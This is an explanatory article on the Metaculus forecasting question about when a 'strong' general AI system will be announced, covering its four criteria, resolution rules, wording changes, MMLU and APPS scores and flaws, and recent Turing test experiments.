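# The Metaculus general AI question: its four requirements and its forecast dates

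## What the question asks and how it would be settled

The general AI question is a forecasting question on the website Metaculus. It asks when someone will first publicly describe one AI system with four abilities: passing for human throughout a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, answering exam questions in 57 subjects, solving programming problems like those set in job interviews, and assembling a detailed model car from instructions. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, opened the question on 23 August 2020. Its title is now *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Many people call it the "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) question because Metaculus also has an easier question with nearly the same title. On 6 December 2026, Metaculus showed an estimate of 15 April 2030 from about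 1,900 forecasters.

Metaculus collects forecasts rather than bets. For a question about a date, each user spreads probability over a range of possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into one. A question resolves when it is officially settled under its written rules. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have resolved, and the quartile range runs from the date by which that chance is 25% to the date by which it is 75%. In February 2025, when 1,499 people had forecast, Metaculus showed a median of 4 April 2030 and a quartile range from 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038. The range extended three and a half years before the median and eight years after it. The combined forecast also put 1.7% of the probability after 25 December 2199, which was then the last date on the scale.

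### Where the question came from

The easier question is the older of the two. A Metaculus user listed as Anthony opened it on 18 January 2020. It concerns a "weakly general" AI system and does not require a robot. One complaint was that its detailed criteria did not closely match what people usually mean by AGI, and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read them. Barnett wanted a stricter question. The early title of his question ended in "stronger operationalization". An operationalization is a set of observable tests that stands in for a vague idea. The question's opening lines described it as a duplicate of the older one, with a stronger definition and robotic abilities included.

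Barnett copied parts of the older question's text but raised the standard for the tests. The older question lists things that a typical college-educated person could do easily, while Barnett's lists things "completable by at least some humans". One machine must do all four, but the phrase doesn't require that any one person could. A professional programmer may do badly on exam questions about virology, and someone good at building scale models may never have written code.

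### The four requirements

Manifold, a site where users trade play money on predictions, mirrors the question under the same title and with the same criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, reproduces the Metaculus text as it stood on 15 March 2026. The two versions differ on the exam because of the history of the question's wording.

The first requirement is that the system "reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse with the machine and with human participants and have to tell which is which. Participants may send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. "Adversarial" means that the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the humans, and to unmask the machine. Barnett's question does not specify the number of judges, the share of them that the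 machine must fool, or how much they must know about AI. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a given test was well designed. A separate Metaculus question, about Turing tests alone, has a more exact rule, under which a machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. It also requires every judge and human participant to have an expert's understanding of current AI.

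The next requirement is "general robotic capabilities". The system must satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, using a kit from around 2021 or an equivalent one. It must work autonomously from instructions that a human could read. The question's text, as copied by Longterm Wiki, links to assembly guides from De Agostini, which publishes such kits. Barnett defines the candidate as a software system that may be "equipped with appropriate actuators", meaning motors, arms and grippers. The developers must therefore provide the control software, but they can get the robot's body from any supplier.

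The exam requirement calls for "high competency" in diverse fields. In the March 2026 text, this means a mean accuracy of at least 90% across all 57 subjects in Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

For programming, the system must reach a top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding problems that Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others published in 2021. Strict accuracy gives credit for a problem only if the program passes every test case. "Top-1" means that the system submits one program per problem. Manifold's copy of the criteria explicitly excludes top-k accuracy, where the system writes k programs and the best one counts.

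The requirements differ widely in how much they leave to judgement. For the conversation and the car, a single demonstration is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" one also counts. Accepting a single demonstration is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably" in the Turing-test requirement, because on a plain reading a system that fooled the judges once would qualify even if it would fail the next three times. Allowing similar demonstrations also permits a different kit, or a conversation under slightly different conditions. The exam and the coding problems each have a named dataset and a required score, with no allowance for something similar. Read literally, a system that scored 95% on a newer and harder exam would not meet the exam requirement until it had also passed the old one.

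### One system for everything

All four abilities must belong to the same "unified" system, so one company's exam score and another company's robot cannot be combined to meet the requirements. Barnett writes that the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress aloud and name the objects in front of it while it builds the car. This is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", each specialized for one of the tasks, and not to add a further test of introspection.

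The clause clearly excludes a chat program, a code generator and a robot controller joined by a switch that sends each job to the right one. Other designs are harder to classify. Developers could fine-tune one large network (train it further) on exactly these four tasks. That network would seem to satisfy the clause, since it could do all four and talk about what it was doing, even if it were poor at everything else. Defenders of the wording reply that a single system with such different abilities would have many others too. The clause only restricts how the system is built, though, and does not require those other abilities.

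It is harder still to classify a robotics design in which a language model reads the instructions, plans the assembly and comments on it, while a separately trained network moves the arm. The whole system can report its progress and identify parts, but the network that moves the arm is a specialized sub-system in the ordinary sense of the term. "Integrated enough" is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to decide whether this design qualifies.

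Unity can also delay the date because nobody may bother to combine the abilities in one system, even if AI is capable of it. David Johnston, who forecast on the easier question, described this worry in a comment under a post by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Johnston had thought it plausible that the question's mixture of language tasks and game playing would never become an exciting area of research, so that a system meeting the requirements would appear long after a focused effort could have produced one. Then in May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that held conversations, played video games and controlled a robot arm, and Johnston moved the forecast from 2034 to 2026. The worry is stronger for Barnett's question because conversation, exams, coding and model cars are an odder mixture.

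### Three ways to settle it

Under Manifold's copy of the rules, the question resolves when the first of three things happens: a direct demonstration of one system that meets all the criteria, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet them, or a decision by majority vote of a special committee. The committee consists of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses in good faith solely for this purpose.

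The statement and the vote make the question much easier to settle than the list of tests suggests. A company only has to state credibly that its system could meet the criteria, without entering it in a Turing test or buying a Ferrari kit. Announcing that it had built AGI would not be enough, because the statement must concern these criteria. The rules do not specify who decides whether a statement is credible, which is a real gap because a developer has commercial reasons to make one. On the committee, any two of the three members, Barnett and two experts, can outvote the third.

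Without these routes, the question might stay open for years after a qualifying system had appeared. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 post by the forecaster Jotto999 on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes people who expect to recognize AGI when it arrives and therefore see no risk in loosely worded predictions. The post argues that people should be able to agree afterwards on whether a forecast event happened, and points out that even "the AGI question" on Metaculus had ambiguities that could have prevented its resolution.

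Donald Hobson, another commenter there, listed ways in which a capable system might still fail to count. The test might last an hour and fifty minutes, a coffee spill might leave the judges without audio, or the human participants might type gibberish, so that the judges couldn't tell them from a machine doing the same. Hobson thought the most likely obstacle was that whoever had the system would not be interested in running this test, which would take up researchers' time and a lot of computing. The model car requirement has the same problem, because success at it has no commercial value.

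The words "sufficiently similar" cover the missing ten minutes and arguably the coffee. The administrators can reject a badly designed test, which takes care of the gibberish. If a developer won't demonstrate its system, a company statement or a committee vote can settle the question instead. This remedy has a greater drawback, because the company, or two of the three committee members, would be vouching for abilities that nobody had demonstrated.

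### Which date counts

People may not agree that a system qualifies until months after it appears. Barnett's rule therefore uses the date of the first talk, press release, paper or other public report that describes the system and its capabilities.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper in March 2029 reporting that its new system can converse for hours without revealing that it is a machine, clears the thresholds on the exam and the coding problems, and has built a scale-model car. The evidence is incomplete, and outsiders argue about it all summer. In November the committee finds, by two votes to one, that the system in the March paper meets all four requirements. The question then resolves to the date of the paper, not the date of the vote. A forecaster who had put a good deal of probability on early 2029 was right. Another forecaster, who in June took the absence of a verdict as a sign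 that nothing had happened and moved all their probability to 2030 and later, was wrong because the event had occurred three months earlier.

Small changes to this story would change the date. If the March paper covered only language and code, and the laboratory first reported on the car in August, then August is the better answer, because the rule covers the system's capabilities as well as its existence. If the committee's verdict was about an upgraded version released in October, the date would be in October. Developers revise their models every few months, so disputes over which version first qualified seem likely. If the laboratory had finished the system in 2027 and kept it for internal use, the two years before it was made public would not make the date any earlier.

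The community median is therefore a forecast of when a qualifying system will first be publicly described, not of when the abilities first exist inside a laboratory or when Metaculus resolves the question. The question could still be open after a qualifying system has appeared in public.

### How the wording has changed

Forecasters in 2026 were answering a slightly different question from those in 2020. The exam and the coding problems cannot have been in the original text in their present form, because Barnett opened the question in August 2020, before Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU that September and APPS the following year. The description of the model car as "circa-2021" was almost certainly added later too. The title has also changed. It first referred to an "Artificial General Intelligence system" that would be "publicly known of", and now refers to a "general AI system" and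 a public announcement.

The discussion under the 2022 post includes wording from an intermediate stage of the requirements. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* credits Barnett with proposing solutions to the ambiguities it mentions. In reply, Hobson quoted instructions to change the first and second criteria, followed by almost exactly today's wording on the two-hour conversation and the Ferrari. These passages therefore existed by 2022, at least as proposals. The clause that makes Metaculus's administrators the judges of whether the Turing test is well designed looks newer, since Hobson's quotation requires only that the test be well designed. The exact requirements in August 2020 remain uncertain, except that an early version already included robotic abilities.

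On 13 October 2025, Barnett's question page gave the closing date as 24 December 2199. By April 2026 the closing date was in 2080. The forecast scale in Longterm Wiki's copy of 15 March 2026 already ended in 2079, so the change was made between October and mid-March. The reason is not clear, although a committee including the question's author might have to settle it, and the author is unlikely to be alive in 2199. The change should have little effect on the headline forecast. A median depends on how much probability lies on either side of it, so probability placed in the year 2150 counts the same if it moves into a single category for everything after 2079.

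The change to the exam matters more. An earlier version of the question, which Manifold's mirror keeps, required at least 75% accuracy in every subject as well as the 90% mean. By February 2026, only the mean requirement remained. The date of this edit is uncertain. The March 2026 text links to a copy of the De Agostini guides that the Internet Archive saved on 9 January 2025, so someone revised the question after that day, but that may have been a separate edit.

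The old floor could exclude systems with a high average. Suppose a system scores 91% in 56 of the 57 subjects. A mean of 90% requires 57 × 90 = 5,130 points, and the system already has 56 × 91 = 5,096, so it can pass with 34% in the last subject, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Under the earlier text, this system would have failed, as would one that scored 74% in the last subject and 98% in all the others.

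The floor may have been dropped because a subject with enough mistakes in its answer key can keep every system below 75%, however much the system knows, and one such subject would have kept the whole question from resolving. The new text is easier to satisfy than the old, so any later move toward earlier dates may come partly from the edit rather than from news about AI.

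## Scores on the subject exam and the coding problems

AI systems first reached the 90% average required on the subject exam in December 2023. The coding problems have the same threshold, but the leading laboratories no longer publish results on them, so the evidence that a current system would pass is indirect.

### How the exam works

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU as a test of how much language models learn from reading huge amounts of text. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

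One high school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76 because both ends of the list count. Anyone who only subtracts 25 from 100 will choose 75.

In the original procedure, the tester shows the model up to five solved questions from the same subject and then a new one. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Many later testers let the model reason in writing first, which usually raises the score. The general AI question does not require either procedure.

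It also leaves some doubt about how to calculate the average. A mean accuracy "across all tasks" most naturally means that each subject counts equally, but Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their averages by the number of questions. Suppose an exam has 100 questions in one subject and 900 in another, and a system gets 98% on the first and 88% on the second. Its mean over subjects is 93%, but its mean over questions is 89%, because it answered 98 + 792 = 890 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

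On the real exam, the number of questions per subject varies enough that the choice of mean can decide whether a system passes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, report that 1,534 of the exam's 14,042 questions are on professional law. That subject therefore makes up 11% of a mean over questions but less than 2% of a mean over subjects. A system that scored 70% in professional law and 92% in every other subject would average 91.6% over subjects and pass, but 89.6% over questions and fail.

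### From 44% to above 90%

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored 43.9% in the original paper. Its three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question-answering datasets, reached 48.9%. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that people without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%. They estimated 89.8% for experts, using the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where they had one (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and an educated guess where they didn't. The 90% required in the general AI question is practically the same as this expert estimate. The estimate is for a team of specialists, each answering questions in their own field, so no single person would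 be expected to match it.

Scores on the exam rose faster than forecasters expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the exam, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, where forecasters predicted a score of about 57% by June 2022. The actual score was 67.5%, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* describes as well outside their prediction intervals. A year later the record was 86.4%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. The final median forecast there was 86.6%, but this was easy to predict because OpenAI had published GPT-4's score of 86.4% in March 2023.

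Google announced the first score of 90% in December 2023, for its model Gemini Ultra. The model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning, and Google counted the majority answer when enough of the runs agreed. When the model was given five solved examples and answered each question once, without writing out its reasoning, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024. A strict reader could therefore have disputed for some time whether any model had passed.

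That dispute no longer matters much. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* was the main general benchmark through 2023, but *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes frontier models as consistently above 90% on it. Scores that high hardly distinguish the leading models from one another, and researchers have turned to harder tests. New record scores on the exam attract little interest, so the latest exact figure is a poor guide to how good the best systems are.

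### Wrong answers in the key

Some of the missing points are due to errors in the exam. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain errors. One formal logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that it does not include. In college chemistry, faulty copying sometimes turned the end of a long question into option A and pushed the real option D off the list.

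Virology is by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 sampled questions. The answer key is wrong for 33 of them. Another 4 have no correct option, 4 have more than one, and 16 are unclear.

These counts make it possible to test whether a system could have met the old floor of 75% in every subject. A system that always picks the correct option when there is one would lose the 33 questions with a wrong key and, apart from lucky guesses, the 4 with no correct option. It would score about 63% on the sample, even with full credit for every unclear question.

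The whole subject has 166 questions, so a score of 75% takes 125 correct answers and allows 41 losses. The sample already accounts for 37 of those. The remaining 66 questions could contain no more than four such errors, but at the sample's rate they would contain about 24. A system with perfect knowledge of virology would therefore almost certainly have scored below the floor.

Models' actual scores fit this calculation. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones.

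College chemistry would have been nearly as bad. The experts checked all 100 questions and found 21 with wrong answer keys and 2 with no correct option. A system that made no mistakes would therefore score 77, and it could make only two mistakes and still pass.

A system could still have passed by reproducing the answer key's errors, most plausibly because it had memorized them. Gema and colleagues saw hints of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. In virology, a system that had memorized the key would have been more likely to reach the floor than one that knew the correct answers.

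A system could still meet the present requirement despite the errors. With each subject weighted equally, about 94% of the sampled questions were sound. A system that missed every faulty question would reach a mean of 90% if it answered about 96% of the sound ones correctly. However, a score in the low nineties may be close to the highest a system can achieve through knowledge alone.

### The exam question that has already resolved

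Metaculus also had a question about this exam alone, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020). It opened on 28 September 2020, the month the exam appeared, and resolved with the date 20 June 2025. The last community median, from 91 forecasters, was 18 August 2025.

An error of two months is small for a question that opened almost five years earlier, but it measures only the final forecast. When 90 people had forecast and the question was still open, Metaculus showed a median of 21 November 2025, five months after the date in the resolution. The combined forecast was also far from certain, with a quartile range from 8 December 2024 to 3 April 2027 and a 6.7% probability of a date after December 2039.

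The reason for the June date is uncertain. It seems inconsistent with a rule requiring only a 90% average, because Google had announced such a score 18 months earlier. A rule about testing procedure might have excluded Google's score because it relied on 32 attempts per question. A minimum score on each subject, like the one in the general AI question's earlier text, would also explain the delay. But virology would then have been as much of an obstacle in June 2025 as before, unless the successful model had learned the incorrect answer keys or Metaculus accepted a corrected version of the exam.

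The general AI question now requires only the mean, so whatever delayed the separate question need not delay this requirement.

### How the coding problems work

APPS tests whether a system can write a working program, rather than pick out an answer as in the exam. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. Each problem is described in ordinary English, in 293 words on average. The system writes a program in Python, and the tester runs it on stored inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

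For example, one problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. For 1234 the answer is 6: the substrings 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. A simple program checks every substring. A faster one looks only at each digit and its position, because a number is even if its last digit is even, so an even digit in position 4 adds four substrings to the count. Both programs are correct, but the simple one is very slow on long strings. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's report on its programming model Codex, notes that correct solutions often fail on APPS because they are too slow.

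Hendrycks and colleagues used the websites' difficulty ratings to sort the problems into three levels. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a word, need no complicated algorithm. Interview problems resemble those in technical job interviews and may involve data structures such as trees and graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

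| Level | Problems in total | Problems in the test set | Best strict accuracy in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 1,000 | 3.90% |
| Interview | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.70% |
| Competition | 1,361 | 1,000 | 0.00% |

Strict accuracy has a simple formula. For one problem with k tests, let r be 1 for each test that the program passes and 0 for each test that it fails. The problem's score is then

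s = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

A single failure makes the whole product zero. For n problems,

strict accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If a system's programs pass 20, 19 and 0 of the tests on three problems with 20 tests each, the system has passed 65% of all tests, but its strict accuracy is 33%. "Top-1" means that each s comes from the one program that the system submits.

In 2021, a threshold of 90% at interview level looked very far away. The best model in the paper, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 21 of the 3,000 test problems (0.70%), while the requirement is 2,700. GPT-3 solved one interview problem, and about 59% of its programs for introductory problems were not valid Python. Counting the best of five programs raised the interview-level score of GPT-Neo, an open model, only from 0.57% to 0.80%. Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically on code, solved about 4%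 of introductory problems on the first attempt and 25% with a thousand attempts. The one strong sign of progress was that syntax errors fell quickly as models improved.

### What current systems would probably score

According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a version of DeepMind's AlphaCode with only 1 billion parameters beat GPT-Neo at every difficulty level and the much larger Codex on interview and competition problems. AlphaCode generated large numbers of programs and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem description.

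This method makes it unclear how to apply the rule against top-k accuracy in Manifold's copy of the criteria. The rule clearly forbids a tester from running five programs against the hidden tests and counting the one that passes. It is less clear whether it forbids a system from writing twenty drafts, trying them on the examples in the description and submitting one. Current coding systems routinely run and revise their own code, so people could dispute a score from such a system. The more reasonable reading allows it, because the system never sees the hidden tests and submits only once.

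Later scores are scarce. Researchers using GPT-4 got about 22% on APPS, but that figure does not give the interview-level score separately. The leading laboratories do not publish APPS results for their current models, so the best interview-level score in 2026 is uncertain.

Indirect evidence points to a very high score on the interview-level problems. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its system had solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Hendrycks and colleagues used contests of that kind as the standard for their competition level, which is harder than the interview level. The contest allows repeated submissions, so this was not a top-1 result, but a system that can solve the hardest university contest problems should solve most interview problems easily.

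Low scores on newer coding tests do not contradict this. *DevBench* (2026) measures how well models complete realistic code in six programming languages. GPT-5.5 had the highest single-attempt score, 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 43.3%. Completing someone else's code often means guessing what its author intended, while an APPS problem describes the whole task and usually includes examples. Researchers also design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so a low score on a 2026 test is weak evidence about performance on a test that was hard in 2021.

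The best current systems can probably write correct programs for well over 90% of the interview problems that have sound tests. Whether their official score would exceed 90% also depends on how many problems have unsound tests.

### Faulty test cases

Tests can be wrong in two directions. They can accept an incorrect program, or they can reject a correct one.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for incorrect programs that had passed the tests. The average test problem has 21.2 test cases, but 890 problems have only two and another 765 have only three, together a third of the test set. If the only possible outputs are YES and NO, a program can easily get two tests right by luck. The researchers examined GPT-Neo's programs for the 12 two-test problems it had passed and found that 8 were wrong. For three-test problems, 1 of 6 programs was wrong.

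They nevertheless put the rate of false passes below 1%, because they divided the 8 false passes by all 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not truly solved. False passes made up two-thirds of the problems it had passed. The second figure is more useful for judging how reliable a pass was in 2021, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* also calls the false-positive rate of APPS high. False passes matter less for a strong system, since most of its programs would be correct anyway.

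Correct programs that fail the tests are the greater worry at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed there were none, because the tests came from websites with many users, who would presumably have noticed. However, the team converted the tests from several websites into one format and merged the sites' different ways of judging answers. Similar copying damaged the chemistry questions in MMLU. Some problems also have several valid answers, and a test that accepts only one of them will reject a correct program that gives another.

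Strict accuracy magnifies such mistakes. Suppose one test in 200 is wrong, the errors fall at random, and every problem has 21 tests. The chance that all of a problem's tests are sound is 0.995^21, or about 0.90. A perfect programmer would score about 90% and could pass or fail by luck. The true error rate at interview level is uncertain, and it could determine whether this requirement is easy or impossible.

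### Training on the published questions

Anyone can download both tests with their answers, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this in 2020. If GPT-3 had memorized exam questions, it should have assigned their exact wording an unusually high probability and also answered them unusually well. Across subjects, however, accuracy tended to be lower where the wording was more probable, with a correlation of −0.43 when the prompt included no solved examples. They also noted that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages.

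That check provides little evidence about models whose training data date from years after the exam's release. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports on six newer models. In one experiment, the researchers hid part of each published question and tested whether the model could fill it in. On average, this test flagged 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions as memorized, compared with 5% for random guessing. In another experiment, the researchers reworded the questions, and average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in law and ethics, the subjects with the largest drops. Indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone, which may explain part of that drop. Still, a drop of even a few points would put a model that scored 92% below the threshold.

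*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contaminated tests keep some value, mostly in the few questions that are still difficult and that models have not seen. But on MMLU, many of the questions that strong models still get wrong are probably faulty, so a better score on those would be a sign of memorization.

APPS is at least as exposed to memorization as the subject exam. Its problems came from public websites, and the dataset includes 232,421 solutions by human programmers. Half of the problems form a training set that developers are meant to use. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorization could not explain all of their results, because models did worse on harder problems, while memorized solutions should be equally good at every level of difficulty. This argument is weaker for current models. Solutions to harder problems are often longer and appear in fewer places online,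 so a model that relied on memory would also do worse on them.

None of this would invalidate a passing score under the rules. Metaculus's question about yearly MMLU records excluded models that developers had specifically trained on the exam's data, but the general AI question has no such exclusion for either test. It also refers to interview-level problems "found in the APPS benchmark" without limiting them to the 3,000 in the test set, although a result that included the training problems would convince few people.

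### What a new score would settle

The exam requirement is mostly settled, since several developers have general-purpose models that score above 90%. The same models also write code, so requiring a single unified system doesn't make these two requirements harder to meet.

One published result could settle whether AI meets the coding requirement. Any large laboratory could easily run 3,000 short programs, so the missing score probably reflects a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. A forecaster who expects the general AI question to resolve in the 2030s needs a reason other than programming skill.

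A near miss would be harder to judge if, for example, a laboratory reported 86% and showed that most of the failed problems had broken tests. The system would have the ability that the requirement is meant to measure but not the required score, and under the rules a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can substitute only for the conversation and the model car. Metaculus could change the wording, as it did when it removed the 75% floor from the exam. Otherwise the developers could not credibly state that their system met the criteria, and Barnett's committee would have to decide whether to enforce the score as written or accept the system because it has the intended ability.

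## Experiments with human judges

AI systems have passed five-minute and fifteen-minute Turing tests, in which judges chose the machine over a real person at least half the time. Nobody appears to have published a two-hour test with expert judges, and the existing tests are easier than the one in the general AI question in other ways too.

### How the required test would run

The requirement only outlines the test. In one version that would meet it, each judge holds two conversations side by side, one with the machine and one with a human participant, usually called a confederate. The judge has two hours to try to expose the machine, and might send a photograph of a crowded shelf and ask what is behind the blue jug, send a recording of a song from a noisy street and ask for its title, or request a voice message. At the end the judge says which one is human, and the organizers count the verdicts.

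In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Manifold's copy of the question, participants "can" send images and audio files. The machine doesn't have to send any, but a participant who avoided doing so for two hours would look suspicious. It is also unclear whether the two hours apply to each conversation or to both together. A judge who types to two participants at once gives each about half that time.

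The result could depend on the missing details about judges and the pass mark. Suppose a typical judge has a 70% chance of correctly identifying a certain machine. The machine then has a 30% chance of passing a test with one judge. If it must fool at least five of ten judges who decide independently, its chance falls to 15%. If it must fool at least 50 of 100, it has practically no chance.

It makes more sense to read "reliably" as meaning that the machine would usually pass if the organizers repeated the whole test. The word cannot mean that the machine must fool nearly every judge. When a judge has to choose between one machine and one person, a perfect imitation of a person wins half the time, and a machine would have to seem more human than people do to win 90% of the time.

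### Two fuller sets of rules

In *Bet 1* (2002), Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil, an inventor known for predictions about technology, bet that one would, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet against it.

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and the rules require at least three trials. The judges and candidates communicate only by text, as Kapor emphasized in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's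 median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

The other set of rules is for Barnett's later Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which is about Turing tests alone. "Long" means that the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours, and "informed" means that the judges and confederates must have expert knowledge of AI. "Adversarial" applies to the confederates as well as the judges, and requires the confederates to do their best to show that they are human.

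Suppose that ten judges talk to the AI and to five confederates, then rank all six from most to least human. The pass mark is half the judges and a fifth of the confederates, so the AI passes if at least five judges rank it above at least one confederate, which means anywhere but last. If four judges rank it last, three fifth, two fourth and one first, it passes with six judges. If two of the judges who ranked it fifth had ranked it last, it would have had only four and failed.

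The judges do not have to agree on which confederate seemed less human than the AI. In Barnett's illustration, which also has five confederates, the AI passes if at least half of the judges guess that one of the humans is the impostor.

This is a low pass mark. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would, by chance, be ranked last by one judge in six on average, and would pass 99.8% of such tests. If each judge had a 50% chance of ranking the AI last, it would still pass 62% of the tests. But it would pass three in a row only 24% of the time, so it would hardly count as passing reliably.

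The difficulty of Barnett's later test therefore comes from its participants. Expert judges make it harder, and so do expert confederates, who know which answers a machine could not easily give. Kapor and Kurzweil's rules do not require experts, but they set a higher threshold, since the computer must do about as well as most of the foils. The people who settle the general AI question do not have to follow either set of rules. A computer could win the bet for Kurzweil without receiving a picture or a recording, and Metaculus would then have to decide whether a text-only test was similar enough.

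### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known recent experiments. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported results from five-minute games, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added fifteen-minute games.

In the short games, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine on a split screen and then chose the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

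The strongest machines had a detailed "persona" prompt to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the models had this prompt. When they had a short prompt just to convince the judge that they were human, the rates were 36% and 38%, respectively.

Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Judges chose ELIZA over the human in 23% of its games, so as a group they were not just guessing. They sometimes chose it because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Expert judges would be less likely to make that mistake about how AI behaves.

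Five minutes leaves little time for difficult questions. In the longer experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, and each game had to last the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, and LLaMa won 56%.

Both experiments included LLaMa with the same persona, so its results allow a rough check on the effect of game length. Against Prolific participants, it won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. This suggests that longer tests are harder, but with about 140 or 150 games in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

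Fifteen minutes is only an eighth of the required time. The participants sent only text, and Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or pay judges for correct answers. For future work, they suggest recruiting experts, paying judges for correct answers, and running tests of an hour or several hours, but they do not suggest changing the medium.

### Longer conversations

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026, first released in 2025). At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each judge sat alone with two laptops, one connected to a student or staff member in another room and the other to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

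For comparison, the team also ran the party game from which Alan Turing developed the test in 1950. A man pretends to be a woman, and the judge has to tell him apart from a real woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games, although they took about 24 minutes on average. Turing had asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's role as with a man, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that standard.

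Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' machines passed. Their own data give this little support, because judges were not significantly more likely to answer correctly in longer games. Jones and Bergen's models also passed in games slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand.

The model and its prompt are a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Temtsin and colleagues thought that several more generations of models might be needed before a repeat was worthwhile. They also thought that the result might extend to other language models, but GPT-5's results make that look wrong.

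The judges in this test were not experts either. In 1952 Turing said that the judge should not be an expert on machines, so the team excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. A test that follows Turing on this point would break Barnett's later rules.

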